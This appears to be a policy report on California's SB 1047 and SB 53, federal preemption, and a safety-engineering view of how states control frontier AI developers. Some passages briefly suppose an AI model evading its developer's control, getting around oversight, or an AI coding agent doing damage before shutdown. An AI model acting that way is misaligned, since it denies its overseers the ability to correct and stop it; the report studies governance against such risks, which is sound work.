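# State Frontier AI Laws and Federal Preemption in the United States: Who Controls AI Developers?

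## What it means for a government to control an AI developer

A handful of companies, most of them based in California, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the United States and sell to customers across the country. Congress has passed no general statute on the safety of these models. Since 2024 the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois have written laws for their developers, while the White House and some members of Congress have tried to override state laws of this kind. The dispute is partly about whether AI needs regulating and partly about who should regulate it. A more practical question is whether the laws the states have passed change anything a developer does.

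These laws apply to developers based on how much computation they use to train a model. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on safety plans, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, both define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model whose developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it. Ten thousand processors that each perform 10^15 operations a second, about the peak rate of Nvidia's H100 chip, would need 116 days to reach that threshold. A developer can calculate the figure before training begins, and nobody has to agree first on a test of dangerousness. But computation is only a proxy for danger, because better training methods produce more capability from the same amount of it. A model just under the threshold may therefore be as dangerous as an older one well over it. Lawmakers usually add a size test to spare universities and start-ups the heavier duties. SB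 53 defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Control as safety engineers use the word

In ordinary speech, a government controls a company if it can give the company orders. Engineers who study accidents use "control" more precisely. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Nancy Leveson of MIT's aeronautics department presented a model of accidents that covers social and organizational structures as well as machinery. She named it STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) and developed it at length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012).

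Older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, the tank bursts and the fragments injure someone; breaking any link prevents the injury. Leveson argues that complex systems also suffer losses in which no part has failed. The touchdown sensors on the Mars Polar Lander's legs gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and the software both worked as specified, but nothing enforced the constraint that the engines stay on until the spacecraft reached the ground. On this view, safety means enforcing constraints on how a whole system behaves, and accidents result from inadequate control.

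A controller, in this vocabulary, is a person, machine or institution that sets limits on a process and acts to keep the process inside them. Its steps are control actions. Feedback is the information that reaches it about the state of what it controls, and from feedback it builds a process model, its picture of the process, which may be wrong or out of date. A thermostat gets by with a very small process model: the temperature now, the temperature wanted, and a rule or two about heating. Air traffic control needs an enormous one. *Engineering a Safer World* gives four conditions for controlling any process:

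- a goal, such as a limit to maintain;
- the power to affect the state of the system;
- a model of the system;
- the ability to observe what state the system is in.

All four are necessary. A regulator cannot observe without inspectors, however broad its legal powers, and an institute with excellent inspectors still cannot act if it has no legal powers. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a practical guide to the method that grew out of the model, says that simply drawing the loops on paper can make such flaws "painfully obvious". One of its examples is feedback that goes to people who cannot act on it.

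Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to move and their instruments indicated that it had moved when it had not. The designers had wired the indicator to show that power had reached the valve, not whether the valve had moved. Much of the argument over AI transparency laws is about a similar difference. A published safety plan is good evidence that a company has adopted a policy, but weaker evidence that its engineers follow it when they are busy.

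Control loops form a hierarchy. In Leveson's diagram of a regulated American industry, Congress and the state legislatures are at the top. They pass legislation that directs agencies and courts, which in turn control companies through regulations, certification and penalties. Managers turn those requirements into company policy, and engineers apply the policy to the machine. Information travels back up through test results, incident reports, whistleblowers' complaints and hearings. Leveson also lists lobbying as feedback to legislators, which suggests one way a legislator's process model might become inaccurate.

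Every stage of the loop takes time. Standards can take years to write, and by then the technology has changed. A common remedy is to hand responsibility down to people who notice problems sooner. Leveson accepts this in principle. She thinks responsibility is best placed with company management, which directly controls design and operations, and that government should step in where companies are unwilling or unable to act. But she also points to the losses of a Milstar satellite and two Mars probes, which investigators blamed partly on a poor transition from "oversight", where the higher level prescribes, to "insight", where it sets objectives and monitors. A law that lets each developer write its own safety plan relies on insight, and it needs good feedback to work.

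Leveson and Thomas define control as making purposeful decisions toward a goal, usually with supervision of and authority over the party below. Control does not require complete obedience. Air traffic control still controls a pilot who disregards an instruction in order to avoid a crash. Control also differs from influence. A pilot who declares an emergency forces the controllers on the ground to respond but has no authority over them. In this sense, an AI company that talks a legislature out of a bill has influenced the legislature without controlling it.

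### How a control action goes wrong

The handbook's method is STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis. An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. The analyst then draws the control structure, identifies the circumstances in which each control action would be unsafe, and looks for the causes. Circumstances matter because an aircraft, for example, should brake after landing, but braking late in the take-off run would be a disaster. According to the handbook, a control action can be unsafe in only four ways, and these apply about as well to a government agency as to a brake.

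The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each aircraft type before airlines may fly it, and can ground the type later. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The crashes killed 346 people, and in both, software acting on a faulty sensor reading had repeatedly pushed the nose down. After the first crash the FAA issued instructions to pilots and let the fleet keep flying. It grounded the type on 13 March 2019, after China and the European Union had done so, and lifted the order in November 2020, once Boeing had redesigned the system. Investigators later found that Boeing had made the software more powerful during development and that key FAA officials had not known. The agency had a goal and ample power to act, but its process model was of an aircraft with weaker software.

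| Unsafe control action | Grounding an aircraft type | Regulating an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The authority leaves a type with a dangerous fault in service | Officials have no power to halt a release that breaks the developer's own safety plan |
| Given when it does harm | The authority grounds a sound type, and travellers take to more dangerous roads | A disclosure rule forces a developer to reveal details that help attackers |
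| Given too early or too late | The order comes after a second crash | Officials step in when the model has been in use for months |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | Flights resume before the repair works | A rule lapses while the danger remains, or outlives the technology it fitted |

### Applying the method to AI companies and to governments

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied Leveson's ideas to AI and argued that a safety analysis should include the AI model's operators, its users and the institutions around it, as well as the model itself. In one of the paper's examples, several government bodies used linked data registers to make AI-informed decisions about households, within a wider policy structure that harmed thousands of families. An analyst who examined only the software would have missed most of this.

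The most relevant application to frontier developers is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026). They constructed a generic company from published safety frameworks, model documentation and statutes, then asked who controlled what when that company used an AI coding agent internally. The public record had fairly detailed information on enforcement mechanisms, such as access controls and code review, but little on who governs them. It named no one to carry out four control actions: maintaining access policy, assessing catastrophic risk and summarizing it each quarter, pausing or restricting a system, and reporting incidents. It also named a controller with authority to widen a deployment but none with authority to narrow one. Somebody inside each company may well hold these responsibilities, as the paper acknowledges, but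 outsiders cannot tell. This is a problem for legislatures because the risk assessments and quarterly summaries correspond to existing legal duties. The unsafe control actions they identified also include ordering an AI agent to shut down only after it has done damage, perhaps because approval was slow or the alert sat in a queue.

Publishing more would fill some of these gaps if somebody can use the information. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied a Dutch city's public register of the algorithms it uses, focusing on a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. Eight people from the municipality, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices helped map the system and identified hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, including citizens' inability to contest a wrong decision. The study is small,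 but it fits earlier research, reviewed in the paper, on how transparency helps accountability when there are actors able to process the information, who are more often watchdogs and oversight bodies than the general public. The same research reports that having to fill in a register can also discipline an organization by making its staff take stock of what they run. If that holds for AI developers, a duty to publish could change their conduct even if hardly anyone reads what they publish.

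*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) defines control strictly. It requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or constrain what follows while that can still change the outcome, and who answer for failing to do so. Warning, auditing and publishing are not enough, and a power to stop that nobody has ever used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". By this standard, a law that only requires publication gives a state no control. Leveson uses the term more broadly, counting regulation, insurance, lawsuits and even culture as social controls on safety. Her usage is more useful for statutes because it leaves open whether a given duty works, whereas the stricter definition rules out publication before anyone has examined whether it changes anything. The stricter definition is still a good description of what a state would want in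 an emergency.

Treating California or Congress as a controller is an analytical choice that leaves things out. A thermostat has one goal, but legislators often vote for the same statute for different reasons, and some of its provisions express a right or settle a political bargain. Protection for an employee who reports a danger may be worth having as a matter of fairness even if it never prevents an accident. The controller model also fits federalism badly. An engineer who found two controllers with different goals over one process would want to know how they coordinate, but the framers of the Constitution divided power on purpose.

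The method depends on analysts' judgments about what counts as a loss and who counts as a controller, and Carlucci and colleagues say that others working from the same documents would plausibly draw a different structure. De Troya and colleagues consider such choices political. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, applied the method to AI systems but expressly set aside whether anyone should train or deploy more capable ones, which is the question legislators argue about. The analysis can therefore help show whether a legal power can achieve its purpose, but not whether a state ought to have that power.

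### Why a state can regulate a company that sells nationwide

The Constitution gives the federal government a list of powers, and the Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states or the people. States keep a broad authority, called the police power, to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of their residents. They use it to license doctors and set building codes, and they need no special permission to apply it to a new technology.

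A company that sells in a state must obey that state's law on those sales, even if its offices are elsewhere, and the state's courts can generally hear cases that arise from them. State law reaches further with AI than with most goods. A carmaker can build one version for California and another for everyone else. An AI developer can withhold a model from one state or alter the service there, but the expensive work of training and testing the underlying model happens once. A California rule about how developers test their models is therefore likely to affect the model that Texans use. Supporters of state laws count on this wider effect, and opponents object to it.

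The Constitution limits state AI laws. The Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court reads it as restricting the states too. They may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or place burdens on interstate commerce that are clearly excessive compared with the local benefits. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made it harder to overturn a state AI law on these grounds. The Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs raised in cramped conditions, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The justices disagreed about how to weigh the burdens, but they declined to hold a state law invalid merely because it changes how people do business elsewhere.

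The First Amendment limits a government's power to compel speech, so it bears especially on transparency duties. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A safety plan for an AI model seems closer to product information than to an opinion on a contested social topic, but the Supreme Court has not decided how to classify a duty to disclose one.

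### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to apply them over contrary state law. This displacement of state law is called preemption. The clause does not give Congress power to legislate on new subjects, but Congress's existing power over interstate commerce would easily cover the sale of AI models.

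In express preemption, the plainest kind, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some matter. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enforcing laws related to airline prices, routes or services. Congress can set a floor, which displaces only weaker state rules, or a ceiling, which forbids states to go beyond the federal rule. It can also add a savings clause that lists the state laws it leaves alone.

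Courts also find preemption where Congress has not spelled it out. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law stands in the way of what Congress set out to do. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), state claims against makers of generic drugs failed because state law would have required them to strengthen their warning labels, while federal law forbade them to change the labels on their own. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), Honda could have fitted an airbag without breaking any federal rule, but the lawsuit was preempted because it in effect demanded airbags at once, which would have blocked federal regulators' plan to phase in a mix of restraints.

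Field preemption can invalidate a state law that does not conflict with any federal law. Courts may infer that Congress left the states no room to regulate a subject if federal regulation of it is thorough enough or the federal interest in it is dominant enough. The Supreme Court used this reasoning to strike down a city's night-time curfew on jets in *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal* (1973). Neither kind of implied preemption has much basis for frontier AI so long as Congress has enacted no regulatory scheme that a state law could obstruct or that could occupy the field.

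Congress cannot simply order state legislatures to leave a subject alone. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, the Supreme Court explained that a preemption provision must restrict private parties or give them rights. The Airline Deregulation Act qualified because it gives carriers a freedom from state regulation. A bill that bans state AI rules would presumably have to be read similarly.

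An executive order is even less able to override state law, because it is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and the Supremacy Clause gives priority to the laws of the United States. When President Truman seized the steel mills by executive order, the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) that a president's power to act must come from a statute or the Constitution. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is closer to the AI dispute. The Court held that President George W. Bush's memorandum directing state courts to give effect to an international judgment did not displace Texas's rules of procedure. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court added that the enforcement priorities and preferences of federal officers do not preempt state law.

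A president can still use an executive order to direct the Justice Department to sue a state, tell agencies to attach conditions to federal money where Congress has allowed it, or ask an agency to write regulations, which do preempt state law if a statute gives the agency the authority. But each of these actions depends on a court or an act of Congress. The state law stands until one of them succeeds, though the threat may influence legislators who are deciding whether to pass another.

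### Four questions for any legal power

Preemption, in the engineers' terms, takes away a state's power to act, and may take away its sight as well if it also ends a duty to report. To judge what a state has gained from a law, or would lose to a federal one, it helps to put the same questions to every legal power:

- What goal does it set? A law may fix a level of safety that the developer must reach, or require only that the developer choose a level and state it.
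- What does it let the state do? The answers range from forbidding a release, through fines and lawsuits, to nothing beyond receiving a document.
- What does it let the state see? Officials may get to inspect the models and the company's records, or may have only the company's own account of them.
- How fast does it work? A power that takes effect after the harm can punish and deter, but it cannot interrupt.

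This report asks no separate question about the condition that a controller have a model of the process, because legislators cannot enact an accurate understanding of what happens inside an AI company. They can only arrange for officials who are able to form that understanding to receive information in time.

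## The power to forbid a release: California's SB 1047 and its veto

California's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was the clearest attempt by a state to command AI developers directly. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Both houses passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. New York's 2025 bill contained a similar ban until late amendments removed it.

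### Which models and which harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained using more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million based on average cloud prices when training began. The two thresholds coincide at a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. Below that price, a model could exceed 10^26 operations and still fall outside the bill.

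A company that fine-tuned another developer's covered model, adjusting it with further training, would also have counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset both computing thresholds every year, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not have changed the dollar amounts, which the bill set and tied to inflation.

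The bill's duties turned on the idea of a critical harm, which could take four forms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- losses on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
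- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, so a developer would not have been responsible for harm from a model that repeated a chemistry textbook.

### The duties in order

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and tampering, including by highly skilled attackers, and be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. Its written safety and security protocol had to describe its tests, its safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Senior staff had to ensure that the developer carried out the protocol. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general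 the full text on request.

Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could reasonably cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It would also have had to take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have made the model available to customers or the public, or used it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. A company that used an unreleased model to work on the company's own code, the case Carlucci and colleagues analysed, would have had to meet the same standard as one launching a product.

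Once a model was in use, the developer would have had to send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. From 2026, it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit. The bill gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a critical failure of its controls, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. This duty was not limited to released models, so it would have covered a theft before launch.

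The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing to train a covered model, assess whether the customer meant to train one, and be able to cut the customer off. These rules would have applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, fast enough to perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

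For any violation, the attorney general could sue for an injunction, damages, punitive damages and legal fees. The main civil penalty applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener had accepted that restriction in August to address fears of premature enforcement, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. If the computing cost $100 million, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

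### What California could have stopped, and when

The bill's goal was a loosely defined level of safety. A court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable and whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The bill required the court to consider, among other factors, how the developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Industry custom would therefore have shaped much of the standard, and a developer could have defended a weak protocol by showing that its rivals' protocols were also weak.

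SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a judge to block a model's release or order its withdrawal. The attorney general would not have had to wait for harm, because the bill's limits on penalties did not apply to injunctions. But developers would not have needed official approval before releasing a model. Wiener had turned down proposals to require a licence before training, according to *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*, in the newsletter Transformer. Officials also could not have halted a release without going to court, whereas the FAA grounded the 737 MAX by its own order, and later federal proposals would allow emergency orders for AI. The developer would have run the tests, interpreted them and made the first decision about release. To stop a release, the attorney general would have had to disagree with the company and persuade a judge.

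The bill's weak point was how little the attorney general would have known before a launch. The office would have had the safety protocol, any incident reports, and whatever employees chose to disclose under the bill's whistleblower protections, but the developer would have kept the test results. The bill did not require notice of a planned release, and developers had up to 30 days after a release to submit the first compliance statement. Without a warning from somebody inside the company, California could probably have acted only after a dangerous model was already in use.

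A late injunction still helps if the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off. It does little once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone can then copy and run them. The bill's shutdown duty covered only the copies a developer controlled.

Earlier versions of the bill would have given the state more expertise by creating a Frontier Model Division, a new agency to oversee developers, but the August amendments removed it. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* explained that under the final version, compliance statements and incident reports would go to the attorney general's office, while the Board of Frontier Models would handle guidance, thresholds and audits. No board member would have been responsible for examining a particular model before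 its release.

The ban would probably have had most of its effect inside the companies. An executive about to sign a compliance statement would have known that the test records might become evidence in court, with damages as well as penalties at stake, and would have had reason to be cautious even if the state never sued. The ban was much weaker than a licensing requirement, though many of the bill's critics wrote as if the bill contained one.

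### Votes, supporters and opponents

The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the amendments the next day by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante (2024), in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced slightly different counts at the time, giving 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29–9 in its release on the Senate vote.

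The bill divided people who usually agree about technology. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, supported it, and Hinton called for "legislation with real teeth" (Tech Brew, 2024). Elon Musk, who owns an AI developer, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported it. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, opposed it, as did OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. After the August amendments, Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but still found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous", according to *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (West Hawaii Today, 2024).

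Some opponents objected to provisions that Wiener later changed. In a June 2024 letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), a coalition objected that developers would have to guarantee before training that nobody could misuse their models. The final text required reasonable care instead. Y Combinator organized a letter from start-ups warning that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The August amendments removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications, which was the bill's only new source of criminal liability.

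The objection about open models was harder to answer. Small companies can build on advanced models because large companies publish the weights. The House Science Committee Democrats argued in a letter to Wiener that developers who might be liable for strangers' misuse would stop publishing them. The bill's defenders could reply that anyone who spent heavily on fine-tuning took on the duties of a developer, and that nobody had to shut down copies beyond their control. But the original developer still had to consider what others might do to the model, including removing its safeguards, which can cost far less than $10 million. The final text did not settle the matter. Its list of "derivative" models included lightly fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost *more* than $10 million, which looks like a drafting mistake, while the protocol still had to address modifications in general.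 A cautious lawyer might well have advised against publishing the weights.

### Newsom's reasons and the replies to them

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to the design of SB 1047 but did not argue for leaving the industry alone. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the claim that California has no role in addressing risks to national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

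Newsom first argued that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He thought a rule should look at a system's actual risks. One reply is that the bill could be widened to cover smaller models, and that omitting them didn't justify leaving the largest ones unregulated too. A better reply is that some of the bill's duties began before training, when there was no model to test and a developer could calculate little besides computation and cost. Dangerous small models were also at least as hypothetical as dangerous large ones in September 2024.

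Better evidence for Newsom's point emerged within months. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by a group he convened after the veto, describes how developers had learned to improve results by giving a model more computing time while it answers a question. A count of training operations does not capture this extra computing. The report's examples are OpenAI's o1 and o3, and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 also showed that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen.

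DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of renting chips for the final training run at under $6 million, excluding earlier research. Supporters of the bill had said that regulators could adjust the computing threshold as the technology changed, but however far the Government Operations Agency lowered it, the statute's $100 million cost test would still have excluded the model.

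R1 shows that a very capable model can fall below the computation threshold, but the first model with a given dangerous ability may still exceed it. The warnings that Bommasani and colleagues collected in 2025 came from the biggest developers. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them, and Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. If the largest models tend to reach such abilities first, a computation threshold can give a state early notice, though the state will then need another rule for models that reach them later with less computation. Bommasani and colleagues similarly advised against using computation alone and thought it might work best as an easy first filter to pick out developers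 who deserve a closer look. They cited the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with 10^25 operations poses systemic risk but lets the regulator weigh other criteria, such as test results and the number of users.

Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He was right that context matters for many harms. The same model may be harmless when it drafts advertisements and harmful when it screens job applicants, and a rule about hiring can deal with the second use directly.

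That argument is weaker for the harms in SB 1047. Someone who wants help with a pathogen will not register a high-risk use. A participant in the discussion that Transformer reported said that a terrorist organization would not stop just because its use of a powerful model was illegal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued on thezvi that if developers may build systems unsafely, restrictions on what people do with them afterwards are close to unenforceable. The developer is the last party that can add a safeguard before the model reaches everyone, and it has to do so without knowing who the users will be. If that is right, Wiener's side had the stronger argument, at least for weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

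Finally, Newsom wanted rules to rest on evidence. He wrote that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and cited the federal AI Safety Institute's work on guidance as a better foundation, though the bill already told developers to consider that guidance. Wiener answered in an interview with KQED that people were already trying to cause these harms and that the question was whether AI would make it easier for them. His answer establishes a motive but gives little evidence of how much a model adds to what a determined attacker can do.

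A stronger answer is that the companies held much of the missing evidence, and the bill would have produced more of it through repeatable test records, audits and incident reports. This argument supports the reporting duties more than the ban, because one can favour collecting evidence and still think it too early to forbid a release based on it. Newsom did not separate the reporting duties from the ban in his message, and a California governor cannot veto only part of a policy bill.

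The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill's 30 votes in the 40-member Senate would have been enough, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of the 54 needed, and the bill lapsed.

### The working group and its report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that outside experts would help develop new safeguards. The best known was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047 and whose AI start-up had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024). She led the group with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. They published a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and released the final version on 17 June.

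The report took no position on particular bills, but it found that evidence for some of the risks behind SB 1047 had grown since the veto, and even since its own draft. It also took a broader view of evidence than Newsom's message had suggested. It noted that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. It said policymakers could use models, simulations and the history of other industries, and should write rules that generate evidence where it is lacking.

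Bommasani and colleagues took "trust but verify" as their motto. They recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices and pre-release testing, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models in good faith. They argued that much of this would cost little, since companies already produce most of the information for their own use. They acknowledged the objection that disclosure can become a substitute for change, and answered that disclosure works better when the state has a definite plan for using the information.

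They also proposed a system for reporting harm after release, similar to those for aircraft incidents and vaccine side effects. Reporting would be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. The system would begin with a short list of harms, because broad criteria can make important reports hard to find, and the state would widen the list as it learned. They warned that even compulsory systems suffer from underreporting, and that someone has to pay for staff to read the reports. A state that adopted all these proposals would know far more about what developers do.

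The eight principles in the report's summary do not include a power to block a release. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, covered public disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but left out the ban. It also used revenue to determine which developers had heavier duties, although the report had cautioned against classifying AI developers by the usual measures of company size.

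## The duty to publish a safety plan and follow it: California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed Senator Wiener's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. Most of SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and some provisions start a year later, according to the National Law Review. The Senate had passed an early version by 37 votes to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

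The act requires more than transparency. Developers must disclose some information to the public, such as how they test for danger, and other information to the state in confidence. Large developers must also follow their published safety plans. A large developer that ignored its plan would break the law even if the plan was excellent and nothing went wrong. Faithfully following a careless plan would comply with the law, though the developer's models might still be dangerous.

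All these duties are in the enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on independent auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*) and ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

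### Which developers and which dangers

The act applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model or has started to. The count of computing operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by training in stages. A start-up that lightly adapts somebody else's frontier model appears to fall outside the act, because whether it counts as a developer depends on how much computing power it used itself.

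Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers. The $500 million revenue test covers the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large company counts as large. An independent laboratory that sells very little falls below the threshold, even if it has raised billions from investors and its models are highly capable. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

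A catastrophic risk, in the act, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
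- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful federal activity and does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage. The requirement that the harm come from a "single incident" excludes much more. Twenty thousand separate frauds costing victims $100,000 each would do $2 billion of damage without meeting the definition, unless a court treated them as one incident.

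### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The legislature did not invent these documents. It noted in the act's findings that the major developers already published them voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

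- building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
- setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applying safeguards in response to those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
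- updating the framework, and deciding when it has changed a model enough to need a new public report;
- securing unreleased model weights against outsiders and its own staff;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- governing itself so that all this happens;
- managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

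The list leaves nearly all the substance to the developer. The second item concerns thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", and the act sets no level of danger at which the developer must hold a model back. A developer could arguably satisfy the item on outside assessors by explaining in its framework why it uses none. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described this approach as lighter than SB 1047's, with requirements that companies can fill in as they establish best practices.

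Even so, once a developer has made these choices, it is legally bound by them. The section that creates the framework duty requires the developer to "comply with" its framework, and the penalty section separately lists failure to do so. The official summary at the top of the act mentions only writing, implementing and publishing the framework, so someone who reads only the summary could miss this.

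How much a framework binds its author depends on its wording. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that helps novices complete a dangerous laboratory task in more than a fifth of trials, unless outside testers have failed to get past its safeguards. A competitor promises to "assess biological risks and apply appropriate safeguards". Each then releases a model that helps novices in a third of trials, with safeguards that no outsider has tested. The first company has clearly broken its framework and the law. The competitor can say that it assessed the risks and thought its safeguards appropriate, and the attorney general would struggle to prove otherwise.

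The act therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer vague promises. Companies also face pressure to be specific, since customers and journalists can compare frameworks, and each framework must at least address standards and best practice. But the act does not penalize vagueness itself, provided the framework covers the ten required matters.

A developer can also change its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone to approve the change or accept the justification. The 30 days run from the change, so a company may lawfully follow a new rule for almost a month before the public can read it. A later change would not excuse an earlier breach, though, so the dates on internal documents could decide a case.

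A developer could make its promises harder to withdraw. The framework must cover how the company updates it, so the company could include a clause requiring a board vote and a month's public notice before weakening any threshold. An executive who skipped those steps would then put the company in breach of the statute. But the act doesn't require such a clause, and a developer that included one could later remove it by the same procedure.

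### The public report at release

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The basic report lists the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use, little of which concerns catastrophic risk.

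Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, say how much outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else they did to follow the framework for that model. A developer can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

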